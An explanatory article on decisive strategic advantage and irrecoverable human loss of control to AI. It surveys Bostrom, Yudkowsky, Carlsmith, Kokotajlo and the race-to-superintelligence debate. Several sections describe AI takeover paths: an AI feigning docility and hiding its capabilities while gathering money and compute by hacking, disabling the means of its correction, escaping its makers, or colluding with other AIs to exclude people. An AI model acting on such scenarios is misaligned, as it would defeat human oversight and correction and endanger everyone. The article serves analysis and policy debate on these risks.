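# Decisive strategic advantage and humanity's loss of control to AI

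## The two ideas and the question between them

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else so large that whoever holds it could take over the world. The phrase comes from writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where some writers expect that a company, a government or an AI system could one day get that far ahead. Writers on the subject also worry about humanity's loss of control, a future in which people no longer decide what happens to the world and cannot regain that power. Many treat the two as a single event, in which one actor gains a decisive lead and everyone else then has to live with whatever that actor wants. Others think people could lose control permanently even if no single actor ever became strong enough to conquer the rest.

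The worry about a decisive strategic advantage is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on, until people were left far behind, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the resulting lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a word for AI far more capable than any human. The idea has since entered politics, usually under other names. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, takes two phrases to mean what Bostrom meant: "robust military superiority", used by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and "decisive economic and military advantage", used by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI.

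### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This describes an ability, so a government could hold a decisive advantage for years and still leave every other country alone.

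Pimpale objects to this part of the definition. Suppose a weapon would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it but a democracy would not, so Pimpale argues that it hardly counts as a decisive advantage for the democracy. Pimpale therefore requires the holder to have the "plausible political will" to act. This condition is sensible for forecasting what a particular government will do next year, but it is less helpful for thinking about human control over the long run, because will can change much faster than capability. An election, a coup or a theft could give an unused advantage to someone who wants to use it.

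The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. One of Grace's readers gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that many local allies joined the Spaniards and that European diseases did much of the killing. Even if the first reader is right, the same few hundred men would not have succeeded in Europe, where their neighbours also had steel and horses.

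Finally, domination is harder to achieve than destruction. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. An AI that killed a large part of humanity and was destroyed in the attempt would not have had a decisive advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposed a separate term for that kind of danger, "major strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society.

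Being much stronger than one's opponents is not enough either. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and a more extreme case, North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weaker example than it looks, because nobody has had much reason to subdue it and anyone willing to kill the islanders could do so. Mateusz partly concedes this by speaking of imposing one's will at an "acceptable moral cost". But what counts as acceptable depends on who holds the advantage, so a ruler or an AI system without scruples could impose its will with a smaller lead than a democracy would need.

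### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is the usual historical test case. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world. Either it had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or it never had one.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead would not, and he invited people who knew the history better to correct him. Some people early in the nuclear era had similar views. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to press its advantage, and Pimpale records that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union got the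 bomb.

Grace's readers sent corrections, mostly about hardware. Their estimates of the American stockpile in 1948 ranged from a dozen weapons, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance, to a little under a hundred. Each had a yield of roughly 20 kilotons. The B-29s that had to carry them were slow enough for the new jet fighters to shoot down. The longer-range B-36 entered service in June 1948, but according to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, a popular military history article, the fleet was not fully operational until 1951. The same article cites a 1945 US Army Air Forces study that concluded that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret sites that American planners could not have targeted, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. One reader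 added that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, reports that key internal analyses over the years concluded that nuclear weapons would not compel the Soviet Union to surrender.

Judging by its bombs and bombers, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for most of the period, but not the means to dominate the world with it. The stockpile may well have been small and badly kept because the government had decided not to exploit it. Had the government decided otherwise in 1945, wartime production might well have gone on and the bombers might have flown as part of a larger air campaign. That would mean the United States could have acquired a decisive advantage with a few years of effort, not that it already had one.

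Part of the disagreement about whether the advantage was decisive would remain even with perfect knowledge of the arsenal. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, when the United States was still far ahead in the means of delivering bombs, recoiled from the likely death toll of a preventive war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale's definition takes such reluctance into account, but Bostrom's does not.

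Whoever holds a lead can also try to use it for something other than conquest. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the American nuclear monopoly to bring great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react to it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international body attached to the United Nations. The Soviet Union, whose bloc could be outvoted there, refused.

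It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that years passed between the invention of the bomb and its mass production, whereas software is trivial to copy once written. That would make an AI lead usable sooner. An AI lead may also be harder to detect. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that British and American aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and that some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Nobody has a comparable way to detect superintelligence, so an actor might gain a decisive advantage without its rivals knowing, or without being sure of it itself.

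### Takeover, the singleton and permanent loss

Takeover is the actual seizure of power over the world, which a decisive advantage makes possible. A takeover that succeeded and lasted would produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how an actor would get from the advantage to the singleton. The actor would use superintelligence to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and its dominance would become permanent because nobody could then catch up.

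*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same step in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above the states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. A superintelligent AI that escaped its makers' control might take that position instead.

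Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader than either picture suggests. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable. A singleton could also form without a takeover, by agreement or because every advanced culture had come to share the same values. People would not necessarily lose control under a singleton, since in a democratic world republic they would be running it.

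Human control, in a rough working sense, is people's ability to decide what they want for the world's future and reliably bring it about, although writers define it in competing ways. A loss of control is irrecoverable when nothing people can still do has a realistic chance of undoing it. This is stricter than some official usage, such as that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and bases its whole scheme on the difference between extremely costly and impossible recovery. The difference matters because an emergency plan is useful to a government only while recovery is possible, and preventing an irrecoverable loss requires earlier action.

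Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves its most severe category, "strict" loss of control, for the end of the human species. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also includes futures in which people survive, completely marginalised, for as long as the arrangement lasts. Those futures matter here because they are the ones in which it is least obvious that conquest was necessary.

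The point of no return is the time after which a given group can do little to prevent an outcome. It may come well before the outcome. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that it is the date people trying to reduce the risk should care about.

### Four combinations

Whether some actor holds a decisive advantage is one question, and whether people can still recover control is another. Crossing them gives four cases.

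| | People still have control, or could recover it | People have lost control and cannot recover it |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor holds a decisive advantage** | A democratic state gets years ahead in AI and could disarm every rival. It never does, its AI systems go on accepting correction, and other countries eventually catch up. | An AI system escapes its developer, disables all competing projects and the armed forces that might stop it, and sets up a singleton that takes no orders from people. |
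| **No single actor holds one** | Several companies have AI systems of similar strength. One system copies itself to outside computers and does serious damage before engineers and governments shut it down. | Thousands of AI systems with different owners and aims come to run firms, armies and ministries. None could defeat the others. People can no longer direct them, replace them or do without them. |

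The top right is the standard picture, and few people who accept that an AI could gain such an advantage doubt that it could end this way. In the top left, the holder never uses its advantage. This case shows that a decisive advantage does not by itself amount to a loss of control, though everyone outside the leading state depends on that state's continued restraint. If the holder were an AI system, the position would be worse, because people would go on governing only because the system let them. Apollo Research describes a related "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough resources and permissions for a single malfunction to set off a disaster, but no disaster has happened yet. Apollo Research regards such a state as unstable, because every change in the system or its surroundings brings another chance of disaster.

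The dispute is over the bottom-right cell, where control is lost for good and no single actor holds it. A sceptic can argue that this cell is empty because, if no actor is strong enough to dominate, people still have ways to regain control, such as playing rival systems off against each other or rebuilding what they gave away. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for people losing control to one AI system or many, whether they cede it passively or the systems fight for it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Neither paper settles the dispute. The Singapore document requires only that there be "no clear path" back, which is weaker than there being no path, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that losing control at one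 level need not mean losing it at the levels that matter more.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as one actor. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes an economy in which AIs do a growing share of the work and people have ever stronger reasons to turn control over to them. That seems to belong in the bottom-right cell of the table, yet Sotala listed it among the ways in which AIs, in the plural, could gain a decisive advantage over humans. Bostrom's concept of a singleton allows similar grouping, since a world of separate agents with the same values can qualify as one agency. Such a broad definition of an actor can rule out every case in the cell. Grace drew a more useful distinction, in which copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive advantage, because different parties control them and they do not act as a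 strategic unit. If an actor must be able to pursue a strategy as a unit, then the thousands of systems in the table are not one actor, and whether people could ever take the world back from them is an open question.

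## The view that control is lost when one actor can take over

Others can stop an attempt to seize the world until one actor becomes able to defeat everyone else combined. After that, nobody else can correct whatever goes wrong. This is the simplest reason for treating a decisive advantage as the moment when people could lose control for good. Bostrom explained how a single project might reach that position, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, explained what it would mean for the engineers. Advocates of a national race to superintelligence saw the same idea as a reason to get there before a rival.

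### From a fast gain to a singleton

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* begins with the speed of what he calls the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish it before the second had started. If it lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time, and none need ever be far ahead. At speeds in between, either could happen.

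Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply most of the effort at first, but past a point he calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty stays constant, capability then grows exponentially, and a lead in time can become a very large lead in capability. A project six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

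For this reason Bostrom thinks one project could win even if two takeoffs overlapped. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish while its rival was still three months short of the crossover. Imitating the leader would help the rival, but perhaps not for long, since a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. An AI would also leak less information than a company does, because it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. Whether real leads would be large enough is disputed. Christiano argued in Grace's reading group that new technologies usually spread too widely for a small group to dominate with them.

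A project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage, but Bostrom stresses that the power would lie in the system itself, which might use that power against its makers. In his scenario, the AI hides its capabilities and pretends to be docile while its makers could still stop it. It gathers money and computing power by hacking, trading or persuading people to help, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

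Bostrom lists several things that might keep a human organisation from using a decisive advantage, and argues that they would be less likely to stop an AI.

Caution about large gambles is one thing that keeps people from trying to take over. No state would stake all its territory on a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, even though the bet breaks even on average. An AI that valued each additional resource as much as the last might take a bet only slightly better than that. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States in the 1940s would probably have refused even odds of world hegemony or destruction, but that an AI that wanted the resources of the wider universe might have accepted. People also obey rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff, and they know that revolutions often disappoint those who start them. An AI need not have such rules, and a superintelligent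 one might be able to predict the outcome better.

Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then push out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could push out the other 15. This risk gives everyone in the original 100 some reason to leave the existing order alone. A single unified AI would have no co-conspirators to worry about.

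Another deterrent is loss of life, which dissuaded Eisenhower from a preventive war. Bostrom imagines a technological lead so great that its holder could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without injuring anyone. Disarming them would then be much more tempting.

The argument about cost is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on the AI's character and applies equally to a human government. The argument about gambles depends on the AI having open-ended aims. If its makers succeeded in giving it modest aims or firm prohibitions, an AI might be more inhibited than any government. The argument about conspirators applies only to an AI that acts as a unit.

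### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try". Alignment is the work of giving an AI aims that people could safely live with, and the first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. Engineers can study weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot use trial and error on this one, because if it fails nobody will be left to learn from it. Yudkowsky expects that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, so he does not think the problem is insoluble.

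Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea to a decisive advantage. Until an AI has one, any takeover attempt would fail, but afterwards people are safe only if the AI chooses not to try. This is a good reason to treat the advantage as a turning point even if the AI never uses it.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that even thorough testing of a weak AI does not show whether it can be trusted once it is powerful, just as lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion. An AI that knows a takeover attempt would fail has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could succeed.

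Engineers also cannot count on repairing the system later. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a spacecraft that NASA landed on Mars and could update by radio. In November 1982, its engineers sent new software to protect the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI with the wrong aims might deliberately disable the means of correcting it.

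Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that there could be a first critical try, but they disagree with him about how much people can learn before it. Christiano expects a lot of useful feedback from experiments on weaker systems. Carlsmith points out that engineers might catch an AI attempting a takeover too early and learn from that, and that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt by practising in similar enough conditions. Yudkowsky replies that the question is whether people will learn enough. His examples of careful people failing at something new cannot settle this, because the Moon landing shows that such people sometimes succeed. The answer depends on how far lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones, which nobody can measure directly until the strong ones exist.

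One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the AI would face the same problem, since its first attempt at a takeover might also be its last. It might, and that should deter an AI that is unsure of winning, but it would do less to deter one that could wait until it was sure.

Getting through the first critical try would not end the danger either, because people would go on building powerful systems. If each of fifty systems carried an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64 per cent. Yudkowsky guesses in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that the first people to have a powerful AI they can trust must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which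 AI runs, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and not as a recommendation. But an AI that could do this against the wishes of every government would itself be close to having a decisive advantage.

### The race to be first

If someone is going to gain a decisive advantage, it seems to matter a great deal who does, which is why some people call for the United States to race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. The same year, Amodei hoped that military superiority for a coalition of democracies might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Pimpale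 finds similar thinking in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance".

Some of these proposals avoid conquest. Aschenbrenner imagined that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

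*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this outlook the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts it with an "extinction doctrine" held by people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether the winner of the race will be able to control the AI it has built. Advocates of the race assume that it will, so they fear losing control to a hostile government.

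Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. This would require a system that improved too fast for other states to match it or intervene in time, and that could defeat their nuclear deterrents. But a system that could overwhelm every military in the world could also overwhelm the military of the state that built it, so the greater the military advantage it provided, the more dangerous it would be to lose control of it.

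Katzke and Futerman think very fast AI improvement would also make losing control more likely. It leaves little time to develop new safeguards, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor. A race makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from work on control.

Katzke and Futerman's point about the danger to the state that gains the advantage is hard to answer if the advantage comes from one autonomous system. It is weaker if the advantage comes from many separate inventions, such as better sensors and missile defences, which no single AI controls. A state might then dominate its rivals without owning a machine that could overpower the state itself. Katzke and Futerman expect the systems to be autonomous agents, because much of their military value comes from acting without people.

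An advocate of racing could also argue that a state with a comfortable lead would have time to slow down and make its system safe, but rivals would probably notice the lead, given the size of the data centres and supply chains involved. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack the project before it was finished. It would be more likely to hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to slow down. Even if the project succeeded and the AI obeyed its small group of operators, they would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country and would be well placed to stage a coup.

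A state might race despite the danger if it believes that holding back is riskier. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it regards as equally bad. A government that put national survival first would build the system. It would not build it if it thought the chance of China going ahead was 5 per cent.

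They therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. The numbers are invented, and a government that expected to control its superintelligence would value racing alone much more highly. But the example does show that an agreement would have to give each government good evidence that the other is not secretly building superintelligence.

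### The argument in steps

The case for making one actor's decisive advantage the turning point can be set out as follows.

1. An actor without a decisive advantage cannot defeat everyone else combined.
2. So while no actor has one, some coalition is strong enough to stop any actor that tries to seize power over the world.
3. That coalition will form and act in time, because its members would lose too much if the attempt succeeded.
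4. So no actor can seize power over the world and keep it.
5. While no actor can do that, people can still correct their mistakes with AI, including very serious ones.
6. So people cannot lose control for good until some actor gains a decisive advantage.

The first two steps follow almost directly from the definition. The third is a prediction that could fail if the coalition's members distrusted each other or noticed the danger too late. The fifth has some historical support. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes badly wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run societies abroad. None of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

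But the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because the coalition that stops one actor from seizing power might not be on the side of people. The argument needs another premise: *the coalition able to resist consists of people, or of AI systems that answer to them.* Nobody has had to state this premise about earlier struggles for power, because every past coalition consisted of people.

People could lose control to AI even if no actor had a decisive advantage. Suppose that power could be measured and added up, and that people held 20 per cent of it while five AI systems with aims of their own held 16 per cent each. None of the five could defeat the rest, and if one tried, the other four would have good reason to help stop it. But if all five stopped taking orders, people could not overrule them.

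People might get into this position by trying to avoid a takeover. Carlsmith argues that only other powerful AI systems may eventually be able to restrain a powerful AI, and that these systems might together be able to overpower people. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences in that position to strike a bargain among themselves that leaves people out. But Carlsmith notes that the systems might have no way to communicate without people noticing, and that people, or tools with no aims of their own, could do some of the restraining.

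With the extra premise, the argument gives good reason to think that people could defeat any attempt to seize power as long as no single actor has a decisive advantage. But the premise is a substantial claim about the future, and it becomes harder to defend as AI systems take over more of the work of defence. If the systems that protect people from one another's AI are not reliably under human control, then human safety depends on those systems' goals. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a decisive advantage matters because it creates this kind of dependence, which could arise before any one AI was strong enough to seize power alone.

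### What its holders would guard against

People who hold this view want above all to prevent any one actor from getting too far ahead. Carlsmith thinks the world should try to keep power widely distributed and continually improve defences, so that no single AI system is ever able to kill everyone and take over. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the supply chain for computer chips across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Bostrom says governments could watch for a project that is about to pull far ahead of the others. Following the few best-funded projects would be much easier than finding every small group working in secret.

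MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that releasing very capable models openly would help terrorists make biological weapons. They expect superintelligence built in the near future to escape control by default, whoever builds it. They want governments to create an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. They rate the risk of losing control as high if the United States races for dominance, low if the world halts, and in between if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, which works only while each can see what the others are building.

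Katzke and Futerman also favour an international agreement, with inspections to confirm that no state is secretly building superintelligence. Such an agreement could protect people from a rival state and from an AI that escapes its makers' control. Dividing the technology among many owners does less to protect people from an escaped AI, because it does not make any AI system more likely to obey its owner.

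## The view that the date that matters is when it becomes too late

An off switch or an inspection regime would take years to set up, so anyone who wants one has to start long before an actor comes close to a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, generalised this point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an essay the Center on Long-Term Risk published in October 2020. He argues that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should plan around their point of no return, the day they can no longer reduce that risk by much.

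He was thinking partly of career choices. Suppose someone expects AI systems to take over in ten years and spends six of them earning a doctorate. If the last chance to prevent the takeover comes in year five, they graduate too late to help, even though the takeover is still four years away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* reasons similarly about outreach to school and college students, which it rates as much less valuable if the critical developments come in 2027 than if they come in 2035 or 2045. Kokotajlo later added that a decision about graduate school should also allow for nuclear war, pandemics and other things that could end a person's chance to help.

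He thinks the point of no return might come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch, such as the world economy doubling in four years or the first release of a superhuman general AI. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made a similar point about catastrophes in general. For example, the effects of climate change are so delayed that the last chance to prevent them can pass long before they arrive, so Ord would focus on the time when people can still act.

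### Too late with no AI in charge

Kokotajlo gives three examples of a world that is past the point of no return although no AI yet holds political power.

In one of them, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still has it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own agents, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger, so they will release them. Only the first company's agent could oppose those systems, and nobody can trust it either. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to stop them.

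Nobody clearly holds a decisive advantage at that moment. The first company cannot use its agent safely, and the others have not finished theirs. The confined agent is a doubtful case, since it cannot do anything to anyone if its confinement is sound. But if it could talk its guards into releasing it and then defeat everyone else, it already has a decisive advantage, because Bostrom's definition requires only the ability.

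The situation is hopeless because the developers are so close together. A company years ahead could have kept its agent confined while working on alignment. Someone who worried only about one actor getting too far ahead would have found this race reassuring.

In another example, weak, specialised AI systems work throughout the economy and are starting to speed up progress, but none is superhuman. Their capabilities improve much faster than methods for aligning them, but they make so much money that political opposition prevents people from slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power. People worried about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when they would have met less resistance.

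In this example, clearly nobody holds a decisive advantage. None of these AI systems could conquer anything, and the governments that decline to restrain them could still shut down the data centres. But that also makes the example less convincing, because mass unemployment or a bad accident could revive the political will to act. It is too late only if that will does not return in time, or if governments have by then come to depend so heavily on AI that nobody in them can act against it.

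In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Public debate has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Ideological factions hold their attention, and these factions have more money and data, and therefore better persuasion tools, than the people warning about the risk. Kokotajlo adds that those people might also fall apart as a community or get worse at seeking the truth.

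While several factions are fighting over public opinion, none of them dominates the world, though one might come to. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo imagines a company using lobbying and activism, helped by better technology and perhaps some skulduggery, to gain control of the American government rather than fighting a war against it. A faction whose tools could win over all the major powers in this way would have a decisive advantage without building any weapons.

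One critic told Kokotajlo that to bring about a point of no return, persuasion tools would have to be strong enough to make more than half the population do whatever the tools' owner wanted. The critic said the world already has plenty of strife and confusion, and doubted that anyone could predict whether AI would make public reasoning better or worse. Kokotajlo replied that he had something more mundane in mind. He said that propaganda and censorship were getting cheaper and more effective, and that ideological strife had already damaged the handling of COVID-19 and could get much worse.

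The two were partly answering different questions. Persuasion may have to be overwhelming to give its owner control of the world, but much weaker persuasion could keep a small community of specialists from being heard.

### The ball and the net

Whether it is too late in these examples depends on who is trying to prevent the disaster and what they can do. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, Zack M. Davis argued that the point of no return is a feature of somebody's planning, and complained that Kokotajlo's essay seemed to treat it as a fact about the world.

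Davis compared it to a falling one-kilogram ball. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to catch the ball without knowing how strong the available net is. Gravity adds about 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so a net that can stop it at 19.6 metres per second will work for the first two seconds of the fall, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed will work for the first four. Davis thought it would be odd to take the date as given and use it to work out how strong a net to buy.

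Kokotajlo agreed with the substance, but pointed out that he had defined the point at which it becomes too late relative to a "we", a group that has some influence today and could lose it. He had also written that this influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. Davis thought that this gradual loss was the underlying reality and that Kokotajlo had treated it as an afterthought. Davis argued that a pessimist about alignment should think most of the influence was lost long ago, some of it when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

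Kokotajlo answered that he measured the loss relative to whatever influence people have now, however little. He suggested elsewhere that the founding of OpenAI may have been the point of no return for people in 2010, while for people living after it the point could still be years away. He has continued to act as if that point is still ahead. He has since appeared on Lawfare's podcast to discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence that he would have little reason to write if he thought nobody could still change the outcome.

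Another commenter raised a difficulty about what a group "could" do. In the loosest sense it is never too late, because somebody could always type in the source code of a safe superintelligence, but nobody knows what to type. The options that count are the ones a group could find and carry out, and the number of these can grow as well as shrink. A group that learns more about AI each year might gain influence for a while even as time runs out.

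Davis is right that the date when it becomes too late can only be defined relative to a list of options. This matters in practice because a government has much stronger options than a group of researchers, and so has longer to act. But the date can still be worth knowing, just as a patient needs to know when it is too late to operate, even though that depends on the surgery available.

### Influence as a number

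Once the group and its options are fixed, the idea becomes fairly easy to state exactly. Let *B(t)* be the best chance of a good outcome that the group can still achieve at time *t*, using any plan it could realistically find and carry out. Let *N(t)* be the chance of a good outcome if the group does nothing from then on. The group's influence at time *t* is the difference between them:

*I(t) = B(t) − N(t)*

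Having little influence is not always bad news. Suppose researchers have solved alignment and every developer uses the solution. A group working on AI risk might then put the chance of a good outcome at 97 per cent if it does its best and 96 per cent if it disbands. Its influence would be only one percentage point, but it could disband with a clear conscience because a good outcome would be likely either way. If nearly everything had gone wrong instead, the two figures might be 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and the group's influence would again be one point.

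A bad point of no return therefore requires a low best chance as well as low influence. A low best chance is enough to establish both, because *N(t)* cannot be negative, so a group's influence can never exceed its best chance.

People still have to decide how low is too low, and their choice changes the date. The figures in the following illustration are invented.

| Year | Best chance of a good outcome | Chance if the group does nothing | Influence |
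|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 2 | 30% | 8% | 22 points |
| 3 | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| 4 | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| 5 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

If the group decides that it is too late once its best chance falls below 5 per cent, the point of no return comes in year 5. If the threshold is instead a quarter of today's best chance, which is 10 per cent, the point of no return comes in year 4. Both rules are reasonable. The 5 per cent rule is about whether a good outcome is still a realistic possibility, while the quarter rule is closer to Kokotajlo's description of a time when people have significantly less influence than they used to.

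The quarter rule also gives different dates to different people. Someone who takes up the problem in year 3, when the best chance is 12 per cent, will draw the line at 3 per cent and get year 5. Kokotajlo answered Davis by measuring from the present in this way, but doing so can hide large losses. A group that reset its starting point every year could lose nearly all of its original chance without ever crossing the line, because even the fall from 8 per cent to 2 per cent leaves exactly a quarter.

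The group lost most between years 2 and 3, when its best chance fell by 18 points, more than it fell over the next two years. Neither rule picks out this period. A group that aimed to be ready by year 4 would have missed the time when it could have done the most good.

For planning, then, the whole course of the decline is more useful than a single date. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) takes roughly this approach. It starts from all the decisions that will affect how advanced AI turns out, which vary in importance and in how easy they are to influence. These decisions might come close together or in several bursts, or they might gradually matter less as people lose power. The pattern could look different to someone in government than to someone at an AI company. People without access to a company's secrets might not recognise the critical period while living through it.

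The illustration also helps clarify the word "return". A group whose best chance is 2 per cent might get lucky and climb back to the 40 per cent it started with, but the probability of this is at most one in twenty. If it were one in ten, the group's best chance would already be at least a tenth of 40 per cent, which is 4 per cent rather than 2. This assumes that the estimate allows for whatever the group might learn later. By the same arithmetic, the probability of a full recovery from the 8 per cent of year 4 could be as high as one in five, so "no return" would be too strong a phrase for the group's position in that year.

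Nobody has figures like these for real AI. Kokotajlo once estimated a roughly 20 per cent chance that AI would bring about a point of no return within five years, but he admitted in the same exchange that he had no good metrics for forecasting it.

### Which comes first

A decisive advantage depends on how strong one actor is compared with everyone else. A group's best chance depends on that as well as on how much time is left, how much the group knows and whether anyone will listen to it. A group can run out of time, know too little or be ignored while power is still spread among many actors, so a point of no return can come before anyone has a decisive advantage.

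The point of no return can come before any AI is able to take over, even if a single AI eventually conquers the world. A reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI with resources equal to more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by military force, and presumed that the point of no return would come a good while before that. This seems right, since it would be very hard to stop an AI that already commanded a third of the world's output from getting the rest.

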